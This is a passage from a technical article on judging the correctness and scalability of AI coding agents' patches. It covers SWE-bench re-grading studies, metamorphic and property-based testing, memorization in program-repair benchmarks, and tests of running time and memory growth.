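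PROBE's filters probably explain part of the gap. But rewriting the reference patch does not catch every unfair test. A renamed and rearranged version of the pytest fix would still shorten its output to 42 characters, so a test for that limit would pass step 6, and only the language model in step 7 could reject it.

SWE-ABS may also find more real errors. It used a larger model and rejected patches in 251 tasks, while PROBE had tests for only 211. Even without the 53 doubtful tasks, SWE-ABS's average drop is 11.2 points.

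PROBE misses some wrong patches. Li and colleagues ran UTBoost on the same ten agents, this time with GPT-5 mini, and it rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among PROBE's 329. They do not report checking UTBoost's rejections by hand, so some of the rejected patches may be correct, but the small overlap suggests that neither method finds nearly all the wrong patches.

The measured share of wrong patches also depends on the choice of tasks. Jarmak cites a manual review from 2024 that attributed 31 percent of one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench to weak tests. Wang and colleagues note that this review used the full benchmark, which contains many low-quality tasks that the Verified set leaves out.

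The best-supported estimate for SWE-bench Verified and agents up to late 2025 is that about one accepted patch in ten is wrong. Wang and colleagues' figure of 11 percent and PROBE's 8.5 percent both rely partly on people reading the patches, and both probably miss some errors. SWE-ABS's 20 percent could be right, but only if nearly all the patches it rejects are wrong, or if it accepts about as many wrong patches as it rejects correct ones.

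### Tests that reject correct work

Jarmak observes that extra tests can reveal a wrong patch but can't prove a patch correct. The corrected score is therefore still an upper bound on the share of tasks solved correctly, but only if the original and added tests accept every correct patch, and there is good evidence that they don't.

*SWEPatchTest* evaluates models' tests on 82,579 patches that had already passed or failed the benchmarks' official tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only half of the correct patches. Claude Opus 5's tests did better, rejecting 86 percent of the incorrect patches and accepting 67 percent of the correct ones. No configuration judged every patch correctly in more than 9.21 percent of tasks.

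In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed several network addresses. Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and so accepted an incorrect patch. It also rejected a correct patch for not giving an error message when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require.

The labels in SWEPatchTest come from official tests, so some of the patches labelled correct may be wrong. Such errors could not fully explain Sol's low acceptance rate. If 20 of every 100 patches labelled correct were wrong and Sol's tests rejected all 20, they would still have to reject 30 of the 80 correct patches to produce that rate.

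SWE-ABS and PROBE give the test writer the reference patch, which guarantees that the tests accept one correct solution. Agents can write many others.

The benchmark's original tests have the same weakness. OpenAI created the Verified set partly because SWE-bench's tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). The human screening did not remove the problem. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks on which models' results varied between runs, and experienced engineers reviewed each task at least six times. About 82 of those tasks had tests that reject working solutions.

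These errors are large enough to offset each other. SWE-ABS's tests reject 83 of the top agent's 394 accepted patches. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the agent wrote working solutions for all 82 flawed tasks and the benchmark marked every one as a failure. The agent would then have solved 393 tasks, almost exactly its original score, even though the verdict was wrong for a third of the benchmark. The real offset is smaller, because the agent surely passed some of the flawed tasks. Still, a roughly accurate score would be little help in deciding whether to merge a particular patch.

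### Do stronger models make fewer hidden mistakes?

None of the four studies covers a model released after December 2025, so they do not directly measure the agents people use in late 2026, but they do contain some evidence about the trend. Yu and colleagues applied the SWE-ABS tests to many models, all using the same simple command-line agent. The table shows a selection of these models, and its last two columns are calculated from their scores. The last column counts a task as solved correctly only if the patch passes the strengthened tests.

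| Model | Original score | Strengthened score | Accepted patches rejected | Wrong attempts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| o3 | 58.4% | 43.8% | 25% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 71.8% | 56.8% | 21% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |

The original score rises ninefold from the weakest model to the strongest, but the share of accepted patches that fail the new tests falls only from 30 to 22 percent. This share would have fallen much further if the same proportion of each model's wrong patches had passed the original tests, but that proportion rises from 3 percent for the weakest model to 39 percent for the strongest.

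A likely reason is that weak models often produce patches that fix nothing, which any test would catch, while strong models fail by overlooking a case. The new tests also wrongly reject some correct patches, which exaggerates the effect because stronger models produce more correct patches. But even if half of each model's rejected patches were correct, the proportion would still rise from about 1 percent to 24 percent.

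Hidden faults may not disappear as scores improve, and harder benchmarks do not necessarily have better tests. The best agent at the time resolved only 45.9 percent of SWE-Bench Pro, yet the SWE-ABS tests still lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 of its tasks. OpenAI has since reported pass rates of 80.3 percent, but the re-grading studies do not show how many of those newer patches are wrong.

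### These are mostly faults in today's code

The extra tests in all four studies run on the software as the agent left it. They cover cases such as a numeric password, a missing value in one column or a link that passes through two functions. None involves a later edit to the code or a change in a library. When such a test correctly rejects a patch, the patch already has a fault that had gone undetected.

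These methods can't detect a fault that appears only when the code is later changed, because the code passes any fair test of its current behaviour. The agent's `LOG_WARNING()` code, for example, could pass these checks and still break at the next edit.

The `urlize()` case shows how a change-dependent fault can become a present one. Before the agent started work, the function produced correct links but depended on the exact format of `escape()`'s output, which was arguably a change-dependent fault in code written by people. The agent then made the change that exposed this dependency, and its incomplete patch turned it into a present fault.

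Some of the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not classify may later cause similar problems. If no program currently needs the canvas of a reloaded Matplotlib figure, the agent's patch works as well as the developers'. A later feature that uses the canvas would fail with the agent's patch but not with the developers'.

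## Metamorphic testing: checking relations between outputs

Researchers found most of the wrong patches in the re-grading studies by comparing them with the developers' own fixes. A team with an agent's patch for a new bug has no such fix, so someone would have to work out the right answer for every extra test. Metamorphic testing avoids this work by running the program on two or more related inputs and checking whether the outputs have the expected relation. The tester needs to know how the right answers are related, but not what they are.

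### Building new tests from one that passed

Chen, Cheung and Yiu observed in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) that testers usually have no further use for a test once it passes, even though its input and output can suggest other tests. One of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list. It checks the middle item, then searches the left or right half in the same way. The program is faulty because it skips one item too many when it moves to the right half.

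Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly reports that 25 is in position 6. Its neighbours, 18 and 40, must then be in positions 5 and 7. But when a tester searches for them, the program reports that neither is in the list.

It is hard to confirm that a route through a large road network is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from A to B is exactly as long as the shortest route from B to A. A program that returns different lengths for the two has a bug, even if nobody knows the right length.

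### Source input, follow-up input and relation

The tester starts with a source input *x* and applies a transformation *T* to get a follow-up input *x′* = *T*(*x*). A metamorphic relation is a rule that the outputs *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*) must satisfy if the program *f* is correct. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define the relation more generally in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, allowing it to connect two or more inputs and their outputs. The follow-up input can also depend on the source output, as in the list example.

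A test then has four steps:

1. Choose a source input, for instance from an existing test or at random.
2. Transform it into a follow-up input.
3. Run the program on both.
4. Check whether the outputs satisfy the relation.

Take the sine function, for which sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*). Suppose a program approximates it with the formula *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.5 | 0.4794 |
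| Follow-up | π − 0.5 ≈ 2.6416 | 0.6413 |

The outputs should be equal, so at least one is wrong. The relation does not show which one. (It is the second, because the formula is accurate only for small angles.)

Another useful relation is that filling the web shop's last page must not increase the page count. If 25 items need three pages at 10 to a page, then 30 items must also need three. The agent's patch, `items // per_page + 1`, gives three pages for 25 items but four for 30. The source input, 25 items, comes from the customer's bug report, and the patch had passed the test for it. Checking the relation would have exposed the fault even if the tester had never thought about exact multiples.

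### A filter that adds results

Suppose customers of the shop can tick a box to see only available products. One complains that the box hides products they could pre-order, and an agent adds `or p.preorder` to the condition:

```python
def search(products, word, available=False):
    if available:
        return [p for p in products
                if word in p.name and p.in_stock or p.preorder]
    return [p for p in products if word in p.name]
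```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so ticking the box now brings up every pre-order product, whatever the customer typed. The condition needs brackets around `p.in_stock or p.preorder`.

The project's tests use a small catalogue: an in-stock desk lamp, a pre-order floor lamp, a sold-out wall lamp and an in-stock wool rug. They search only for "lamp", with and without the box ticked, and the patch passes. But adding a filter should never add results, so every product in the filtered list must also be in the unfiltered one.

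| Search | Box unticked | Box ticked | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | Desk, floor and wall lamps | Desk and floor lamps | Holds |
| "rug" | Wool rug | Floor lamp, wool rug | Violated |

The relation catches the fault without anyone listing the right results for "rug". But the test still needs a suitable source input, because the search for "lamp" satisfies the relation despite the fault.

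Similar relations have exposed faults in mature software. In *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing*, Zhang and Rigger (2025) replaced part of a database query's condition with the constant it should evaluate to. This replacement must leave the query's results unchanged. They found 45 previously unknown bugs in five widely tested database systems, including 24 logic bugs, which can silently return wrong results.

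### Where relations come from

Testers usually derive relations from a program's specification or from knowledge of its subject. This may take less expertise than it seems. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014), computing students with no commercial experience found 99 relations for five Java programs, and these relations exposed three faults that nobody had planted.

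Liu and colleagues then measured how well the relations detected mutants. For comparison, they ran about 1,000 random tests both without an oracle, which could detect only crashes, and with the original program as the oracle, which could detect any wrong output. On average, three to six arbitrarily chosen relations were enough to close at least 90 percent of the gap in mutant detection between these two methods.

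Of the 99 relations, 19 closed at least 90 percent of the gap on their own, while 14 closed less than 10 percent. The programs were short algorithms with clear specifications, such as multiplying matrices. Much business software has fewer simple relations between outputs, so this result probably overstates how well the method works.

### Wrong relations reject correct programs

A metamorphic test is only as reliable as its relation. If the shop's search shows only the ten best matches, the filter rule no longer applies to the visible results. Ticking the box can remove a sold-out product from the top ten and bring up the product ranked eleventh, so a test that compared the two visible lists would reject a correct program.

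A relation that holds in theory can fail on a computer because of rounding. For example, sin(0) and sin(π) are both 0, but in Python `math.sin(0)` returns 0 while `math.sin(math.pi)` returns about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, because the stored value of π is slightly off. A test that requires the two results to be exactly equal fails, so it needs a small tolerance.

Plausible relations can also have obscure exceptions. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Libyaml, a library that reads YAML configuration files. The test checked that adding spaces at the end of a file did not change its meaning. This is usually true, but some kinds of YAML text block keep those spaces, so the test reported a bug where there was none. A fix written with ChatGPT's help removed the false alarms similar to the examples ChatGPT was given, but others remained.

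How often this happens depends on how carefully the tester justifies the relation. Li and Hai (2026) tested AI-written optimization models in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*. These models are sets of equations that a solver uses to find, for example, the cheapest delivery plan. An earlier method changed a number in the model to an extreme value and reported a fault if the best result changed by less than 5 percent. But if a company has ten trucks and needs six, an extra truck may barely change the best result in a correct model. The earlier method flagged 54.9 percent of the correct models. Li and Hai instead used relations they could prove, such as the rule that extra capacity never makes the best plan worse, and flagged no correct models.

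### Faults that satisfy the relation

A program that returns zero for every input satisfies sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*). More generally, a relation cannot expose a fault if the wrong outputs are related in the same way as the right ones. The page count has several relations like this:

| Relation, at 10 items to a page | Old code | `+ 1` patch | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more items need one more page | Holds | Holds | Holds |
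| Filling the last page adds no page | Holds | Violated | Holds |
| One item beyond a full last page adds a page | Violated | Holds | Holds |

The top relation is true and looks sensible, but it catches neither fault. The other two catch one fault each, which is a reason to use several different relations and keep the ordinary tests.

Li and Hai prove similar limits on testing optimization models. No relation of the kind they study can reveal an error that multiplies every cost by the same positive number, though this error is harmless because the best plan stays the same. Such relations also miss an error in a constraint that never affects any of the tested plans, and a consistent unit error in one quantity, such as grams for kilograms, if the tests alter only that quantity. Swapping all the figures between two interchangeable products can expose the unit error. Their tests detected 56.1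 percent of the main types of error.

A shared misunderstanding is harder to fix. If an agent misreads the request and then derives relations from that misreading, the patch may satisfy all of them and still do the wrong thing.

Relations mostly find undetected faults that already exist, because they must hold for the software as it is today. They can also help find change-dependent faults, since they need no new expected values when conditions change. The hard-coded version of the page count, `(items + 9) // 10`, satisfies the last-page relation while the page size is 10. At a page size of 20, it violates the relation by giving three pages for 25 items but six for the 60 items that would fill those three pages. To expose the fault, an evaluator only has to change the page size and rerun the check. Relations can also cover running time, for example by limiting how much it may grow when the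 input doubles.

### Property-based testing

For a property-based test, the programmer writes a rule that should hold for every valid input and describes how to generate random ones. When an input breaks the rule, the testing tool looks for a simpler input that also breaks it, a step called shrinking. QuickCheck introduced the approach for the Haskell language in 2000, and Hypothesis is the best-known version for Python. The last-page relation looks like this in Hypothesis:

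```python
@given(st.integers(1, 400), st.integers(1, 100))
def test_filling_last_page(items, per_page):
    pages = page_count(items, per_page)
    assert page_count(pages * per_page, per_page) == pages
```

A metamorphic relation is a property that compares two or more runs of a program. Other properties need only one run. Jing and colleagues give the example of a sorting function that loses duplicates, turning [3, 3] into [3]. The output is in order, but it breaks the rule that sorting must keep every element.

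Agents can find real bugs with such tests. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, infer properties and test them with Hypothesis. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the top 80 percent by an automatic score, and judged 56 percent of them valid. One genuine bug was in the numerical library NumPy, where a function for drawing random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned a negative number.

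Many of the false alarms came from wrong relations. For example, the agent assumed that a function that calculates the date of Easter must return a Sunday. Its maintainers replied that the non-Sunday result was intended, because the function can use a different calendar. The researchers initially disagreed about many of the reports (a kappa of 0.31), so even people may find it hard to tell whether a broken property is a bug.

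### What PBT-Bench measures

A study of real packages can show how many of an agent's bug reports are valid, but not how many bugs the agent missed. PBT-Bench measures missed bugs by planting bugs in known places. Jing and colleagues put 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries, across 100 problems. Each bug breaks a documented rule of its library, but the library still passes its own tests, and ordinary random inputs seldom trigger the bug.

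The agent receives the faulty library, its documentation and its existing tests, and writes new tests. It gets credit for a bug if one of those new tests fails on the faulty library and passes after the harness removes only that bug. Eight models tried every problem three times under each of two sets of instructions. One set asked for a test that exposes a bug, and the other for property-based tests covering the documented rules. The researchers later added Claude Opus 4.8.

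| Model | Bugs found, open-ended request | Bugs found, property tests requested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Opus more than doubled its score when it received the property-testing instructions. A shorter prompt that told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification produced almost the entire gain without explaining what kinds of property to look for, so Opus already knew the technique. Under the open-ended request, it found at least one bug in 97 percent of the problems and then usually stopped. Evaluators who want an agent to search thoroughly should therefore ask for that explicitly.

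The reasons for failure also changed. In a sample of failures under the open-ended request, 59 percent involved a wrong expected value, which is an instance of the oracle problem. With property tests, 62 percent of failures occurred because the tests did not generate the right inputs. Half of these happened because the input range was too narrow, and half because the agent told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug.

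The models found fewer of the bugs that depend on a sequence of calls (51 percent on average for the original eight models) than of those that depend on a single condition (66 percent). Different models missed different bugs. Together, all the models under both sets of instructions reliably found 99.5 percent of the bugs, compared with 86.8 percent for the best single pairing of model and instructions.

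These percentages do not predict what share of ordinary bugs an agent would find. Jing and colleagues chose only bugs that a property test can expose, which makes the task easier than real testing. They also dropped or redesigned problems that both Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 solved completely, which makes the task harder and probably lowers those two models' scores relative to other models' scores.

### Testing the patch or testing the repairer

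Researchers also use the term "metamorphic testing" for experiments on the model that writes the patches. They rewrite faulty code without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming a variable, and check whether the model can still fix it. PROBE used similar rewrites for a different purpose, to discard unfair tests. Asgari, De Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies that tested code models this way in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*.

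| | Testing the patch | Testing the repairer |
|---|---|---|
| What runs twice | The patched program | The model that writes patches |
| Source input | A search for "rug" | A faulty function |
| Alteration | Tick the availability box | Rename a variable |
| Required relation | No new results appear | The model fixes both versions |
| A violation means | The patch is wrong for some input | The model's success depends on how the code is written |

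### How much harmless rewrites hurt repair models

In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) applied eight kinds of rewrite to short Java programs with deliberately inserted bugs, producing 1,450 variants. They tested two versions of PLBART and three of CodeT5, older and smaller models that other researchers had trained to repair code. Each model made ten attempts at each bug, which counted as fixed if any attempt passed the tests. The table gives the relative change in the share of bugs fixed, from the worst-affected model to the least affected. It omits one kind of rewrite that applied to only seven bugs.

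| Rewrite | Change in share fixed |
|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | −57% to −51% |
| Wrap code in an error handler | −43% to −10% |
| Exchange `for` and `while` loops | −17% to −5% |
| Swap the sides of an equality check | −14% to −7% |
| Add a log statement | −10% to +2% |
| Rename a method | −8% to −3% |
| Rename a parameter | −6% to +5% |

Rabbi and Yang report drops of over 50 percent under "several transformations" in their abstract, but only local variable renaming had that effect. The error-handler result is also doubtful, because the handler in their example catches and ignores any error. The original code would have stopped on an error, so adding the handler can change what the program does.

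The published success rates also seem to contain an arithmetic mistake. With seven bugs, every success rate should be a multiple of 1/7, or about 14.3 percent, but the rates for the omitted rewrite include 12.5 percent (1/8) and 22.2 percent (2/9). The researchers appear to have added the number of fixed bugs to the total before dividing. With this corrected, CodeT5 base fixed 33 of 100 bugs before local variable renaming and 14 after it. The drops across the five models become 58 to 63 percent, which slightly strengthens the published conclusion about renaming.

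### Memory as an explanation

A model may fail on rewritten code because it has memorized the original. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models for this in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*. They applied nine kinds of rewrite to Defects4J, an old and widely copied collection of Java bugs, and to GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from 2023. Each model received ten prompts for the original version of a bug and ten for the rewritten one. A prompt succeeded if at least one resulting patch passed all the tests.

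| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, rewritten | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 |

The averages hide some complete reversals. Claude fixed one bug in all ten attempts on the original code and in none after the rewrite.

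On the newer bugs, the researchers reported results for only three models. Claude and GPT-4o did slightly better on the rewritten code, while GPT-4o mini's score fell by 8.7 points, a drop that was not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern from memorization, but the comparison used only 15 to 37 bugs per model.

De Koning and colleagues also measured how familiar the original files were to the four open models, using the probability each model assigned to the text. Drops tended to be larger for the most familiar files. But the correlations were modest (0.17 to 0.40, calculated only on the more familiar half), and for three of the models the drops grew again on the least familiar code. Those models may simply be unreliable on unfamiliar code.

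Part of the drop on Defects4J probably comes from how the researchers selected bugs. They counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in their original form. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of fixing a certain kind of bug, and rewriting the bug doesn't change that chance. Among the bugs it fixes at least once in ten tries, its average success rate will be about 15 percent. On ten new tries with the rewritten versions, that rate will fall back to 10 percent. This selection effect matters most for weak models such as StarCoder2 and much less for Claude.

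Newer coding agents show a similar pattern on whole repositories. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded the issues in SWE-bench Verified, renamed the projects' own classes and files, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near each bug. They kept a rearranged or rewritten repository only if the original bug remained and the code still passed the tests of existing behaviour. The share of tasks solved by four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop.

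The same treatment did not lower success on tasks created after the models' release, although the agents needed more steps. This is good evidence that familiarity had raised the original scores, and that the rewritten tasks were not simply harder.

### Why a brittle repairer can write a sturdy patch

None of these experiments shows that the patches themselves are brittle. When a model fixes the original code but not a renamed copy, the researchers learn how the model responds to two prompts. The patch for the original code behaves the same way whether or not the model can fix the copy. The ten Claude patches that passed before the rewrite may all be correct. If Claude remembered the developers' fix, they may even be safer than patches it worked out for itself.

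A model can also be consistently wrong. If it always repaired the page count by adding one, whatever the variables' names, it would satisfy the relation for testing repairers, but the patched code would still show customers an empty page. The studies would not detect this error because they judge patches by the existing tests, and so count plausible patches rather than correct ones.

An evaluator can find out whether a patch is brittle only by keeping the patch fixed and changing its inputs, its environment or the code around it. Results about the repair model still help the evaluator decide how much to trust its next patch. If a model succeeds less often on unfamiliar code than on a well-known benchmark, its patches for unfamiliar code are also less likely to be correct when they pass the tests.

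## Larger inputs: limits, running time and memory

One of the simplest ways to perturb a patch is to give it more data. Larger inputs can expose a defect by pushing a value past a fixed limit, making the program use far more time or memory, or making a rare case occur daily. Each needs a different kind of test.

### Limits and overflow

Programmers call the halving method in Chen, Cheung and Yiu's sorted-list example binary search. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a different fault, in the version that Bloch had written for Java's standard library. It was in the line that finds the middle:

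```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

A Java `int` can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. Suppose the array has 1.5 billion items and the target is in the upper half. After one step, `low` is 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999. Their sum is too large for an `int`, so it wraps around to a negative number. The "middle" becomes position −1,022,483,648, and the program stops with an error. Computing the middle as `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the overflow.

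The fault was in the library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Jon Bentley had published the same calculation in the 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls*, after proving the program correct and testing it. Bloch notes that arrays of a billion items were "inconceivable" in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

Java's library method accepts any array of integers, and the language allows arrays this large, so the library contained an undetected present fault. In a program for a 1986 computer that could never hold a billion items, the same line would have been at most a change-dependent fault. A tester can find the fault without a huge array by testing the midpoint calculation on its own with two large positions.

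Programmers also set limits deliberately. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, has a program that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The program reads the traits that its scoring model uses, called "features", from a file that a database query regenerates every five minutes. It reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60.

According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions on 18 November 2025 made the query return duplicate rows, because the query did not specify a database. The file then contained more than 200 features. The program detected this but had no code to handle the error, so it crashed, and many websites showed error pages for about three hours. An older version of the program kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have blocked real visitors.

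The number of features must have more than tripled from 60 to pass 200. Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but that would give only 120 features. A test with 201 features would have found the problem, but doubling the usual number would not have been enough.

Agents introduce faults of this kind too. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged pull requests in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. One changed a rate limiter, which restricts how often each client may send requests. Afterwards, a client that should have been blocked could get through once more than 1,024 clients were active. Another made a data store fail when a program registered its 32nd type of component. Neither pull request's tests used that many clients or component types.

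### Rare cases that become common

Suppose an agent gives each order in the web shop a random code of eight hexadecimal digits and never checks whether the code is already in use. There are *N* = 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. The chance that at least two of *n* orders share a code is roughly 1 − e^(−*n*²/(2*N*)).

| Orders | Chance of a shared code |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% |
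| 100,000 | 69% |

Ten times as many orders make about a hundred times as many pairs, so the risk grows much faster than the number of orders. The fault is already present when the shop has two orders, and adding more only makes it more likely to cause a failure.

Creating 1,000 test orders would almost certainly reveal nothing. It is easier to make the code generator return the same value twice and check what the shop does. More generally, if a fault affects inputs at random, *n* runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. A thousand clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 percent, which would mean 3,000 failures in a day with a million requests.

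### Running time that grows too fast

Now suppose the shop combines product lists from several suppliers, and an agent writes this function to remove duplicate product codes:

```python
def unique(codes):
    result = []
    for c in codes:
        if c not in result:
            result.append(c)
    return result
```

To evaluate `c not in result`, Python compares `c` with the items in the list one by one. If all the codes are different, 1,000 of them need 499,500 comparisons and a million need about 500 billion. Ten times the input takes about 100 times as long (quadratic growth). The alternative `list(dict.fromkeys(codes))` gives the same result in time roughly proportional to the number of codes (linear growth).

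The table shows how the two diverge if each takes 0.01 seconds on 1,000 rows.

| Rows | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| 10,000 | 0.1 s | 1 s |
| 100,000 | 1 s | 100 s |
| 1,000,000 | 10 s | 10,000 s |

The last figure is 2 hours and 47 minutes. If the shop already imports a million rows and needs the result within minutes, the quadratic function has a present fault that has gone undetected. If the shop has 1,000 products and expects many more, the fault is change-dependent.

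### Measuring the growth rate

When running time follows *T* = *c* × *n*^*k*, taking logarithms gives log *T* = log *c* + *k* log *n*. Plotting log time against log size then gives a straight line with slope *k*, which is 1 for linear growth and 2 for quadratic growth. An evaluator can estimate it as follows:

1. Write a generator that produces inputs of any size with the same mix of contents, such as the same share of duplicate codes.
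2. Run the patched code on *n*, 10*n* and 100*n* items several times each, and take the median time for each size.
3. Fit a line through the three points. With this spacing, the least-squares slope is log₁₀(*T*(100*n*) / *T*(*n*)) / 2.
4. Calculate the slope between neighbouring points as well, to see whether the line bends.
5. Repeat the measurements for the reference patch and for the code before the change.

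In this invented example, both versions also spend 0.02 seconds starting up:

| | Agent's patch | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rows | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| 10,000 rows | 1.02 s | 0.12 s |
| 100,000 rows | 100.02 s | 1.02 s |
| Slope through all three points | 1.76 | 0.77 |
| Slope between the last two | 1.99 | 0.93 |

At 1,000 rows the two patches take about the same time. Start-up time makes up most of the smallest measurement, which pulls both fitted slopes below their true values of 2 and 1. The slope between the two largest sizes is more accurate.

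If the agent's patch has a steeper slope than both the reference patch and the old code, the agent has probably made the program scale worse. A slope of 2 alone is not a defect, because some problems have no faster solution and the developers may have accepted quadratic code.

A computer that is half as fast doubles every time in the table but leaves the slopes unchanged. Whether code meets a fixed time limit depends on the computer, so programmers tend to set generous limits to avoid false alarms. In one pull request that Qi and colleagues examined, an agent added a test requiring a function to handle 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old, supposedly slow code needed about 41 microseconds, so the test would pass even if the function became 2,000 times slower than that. Another agent reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds and added a test with a limit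 of 2 seconds. That test would catch a return to the old code but miss a 25-fold slowdown of the new code.

### What can distort the result

Random variation affects the slope less when the input sizes span a wide range. If one of the end measurements is 20 percent too high, the slope changes by 0.04 when the largest input is 100 times the smallest, and by 0.26 when it is only twice the smallest.

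Counting the instructions the processor executes also reduces noise, because other programs on the computer barely affect the count. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, compared different patches for the same issue. They found statistically detectable differences in 42 percent of 262 cases when they counted instructions, and in 35 percent when they measured elapsed time. However, instruction counts leave out time spent waiting for memory, so both measures are worth recording.

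Caches can make the measured slope too high or too low. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory. When the data no longer fit, each item takes longer to process, so linear code can show a slope above 1. A cache inside the program can hide growth. If it stores the answer from the first run, later runs on the same input take almost no time at any size. Starting a new process for each run avoids this, as long as the program does not save its cache to disk.

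The same procedure works for memory, measuring peak use instead of time. An evaluator should measure both, because programmers often save time by storing results, which takes memory. Qi and colleagues classified 1,262 agent-written performance fixes and found that caching was the main remedy in 20 percent of them, more than any other remedy. A cache that never discards anything can make a program faster in a short test but exhaust its memory after a month.

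### Searching for demanding inputs

A large input can still be easy to process. If nearly all the product codes are duplicates, `result` stays short and the quadratic function looks linear. An evaluator who doesn't know which inputs are difficult has to search for them.

Gong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRACE*, automated this search for programs that language models had translated between C++, Java and Python. They began with problems that had a correct solution in all three languages:

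1. GPT-4o reads the solutions and writes nine short programs that generate large inputs. Writing the inputs out directly would exceed the model's length limit.
2. Each generator runs three times, producing up to 27 inputs.
3. The system keeps an input only if all three solutions run without errors and give the same output.
4. It ranks the inputs by how much time and memory the solutions use, and keeps the five most demanding on each measure.
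5. GPT-4o sees two of the best generators, with measurements of what they produced, and tries to write more demanding ones. The search stops after five rounds, or earlier if a round brings no improvement.

The resulting tests took 8.9 times as long to run as the original ones and used 3.4 times as much memory. In one task, two translations of an algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor both took 0.02 seconds on the small tests. On two numbers above 2 billion, one still took 0.02 seconds and the other took 11.2 seconds.

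Across 1,000 tasks and 28 models, 23.5 percent of the correct code translations needed more than twice the time or memory of the best one. That share would be lower for ordinary code, because Gong and colleagues kept only tasks on which translations differed noticeably. Most of the inefficiency was fairly mild. Of 327 cases they inspected, 66 percent used a less suitable feature of the new language, with a median slowdown of 2.1 times. Only 12 percent involved a poorer implementation of the algorithm, but a few very slow cases raised the average slowdown in this group to 372 times.

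These figures do not show how many translations had a worse growth rate. A single stress test can give the same result for a translation that is three times slower at every input size and one whose slowdown increases with input size.

### Efficiency benchmarks with inputs that are too small

Even benchmarks designed to measure speed often use tiny inputs. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each task in these benchmarks comes with a standard solution and another that is meant to be faster. They ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmarks' own tests, and the second was significantly faster in only 94 of 1,538 tasks (6.11 percent). A test at the usual 5 percent threshold would flag about 77 tasks by chance, but 92 of the 94 differences were large, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

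Le and colleagues then inspected 308 of the other tasks. In 99, the "faster" solution contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those it was identical to the standard one. The remaining 209 contained a potential improvement that the tests did not reveal. One task is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution tries every group of three, while the faster one takes a number of steps that grows only with the square of the list's length. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, for which the standard solution needs at most 20 steps and the faster one at most 14. For 1,000 numbers, they would need about 166 million and 500,000 steps, respectively.

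More demanding tests written by language models revealed a difference in 45 to 49 percent of the 209 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions were significantly faster than the standard ones in 10 percent of all tasks with the original tests, and in about 45 percent with the new tests. Small inputs can therefore hide speed gains as well as slowdowns.

### How agents' changes to real projects scale

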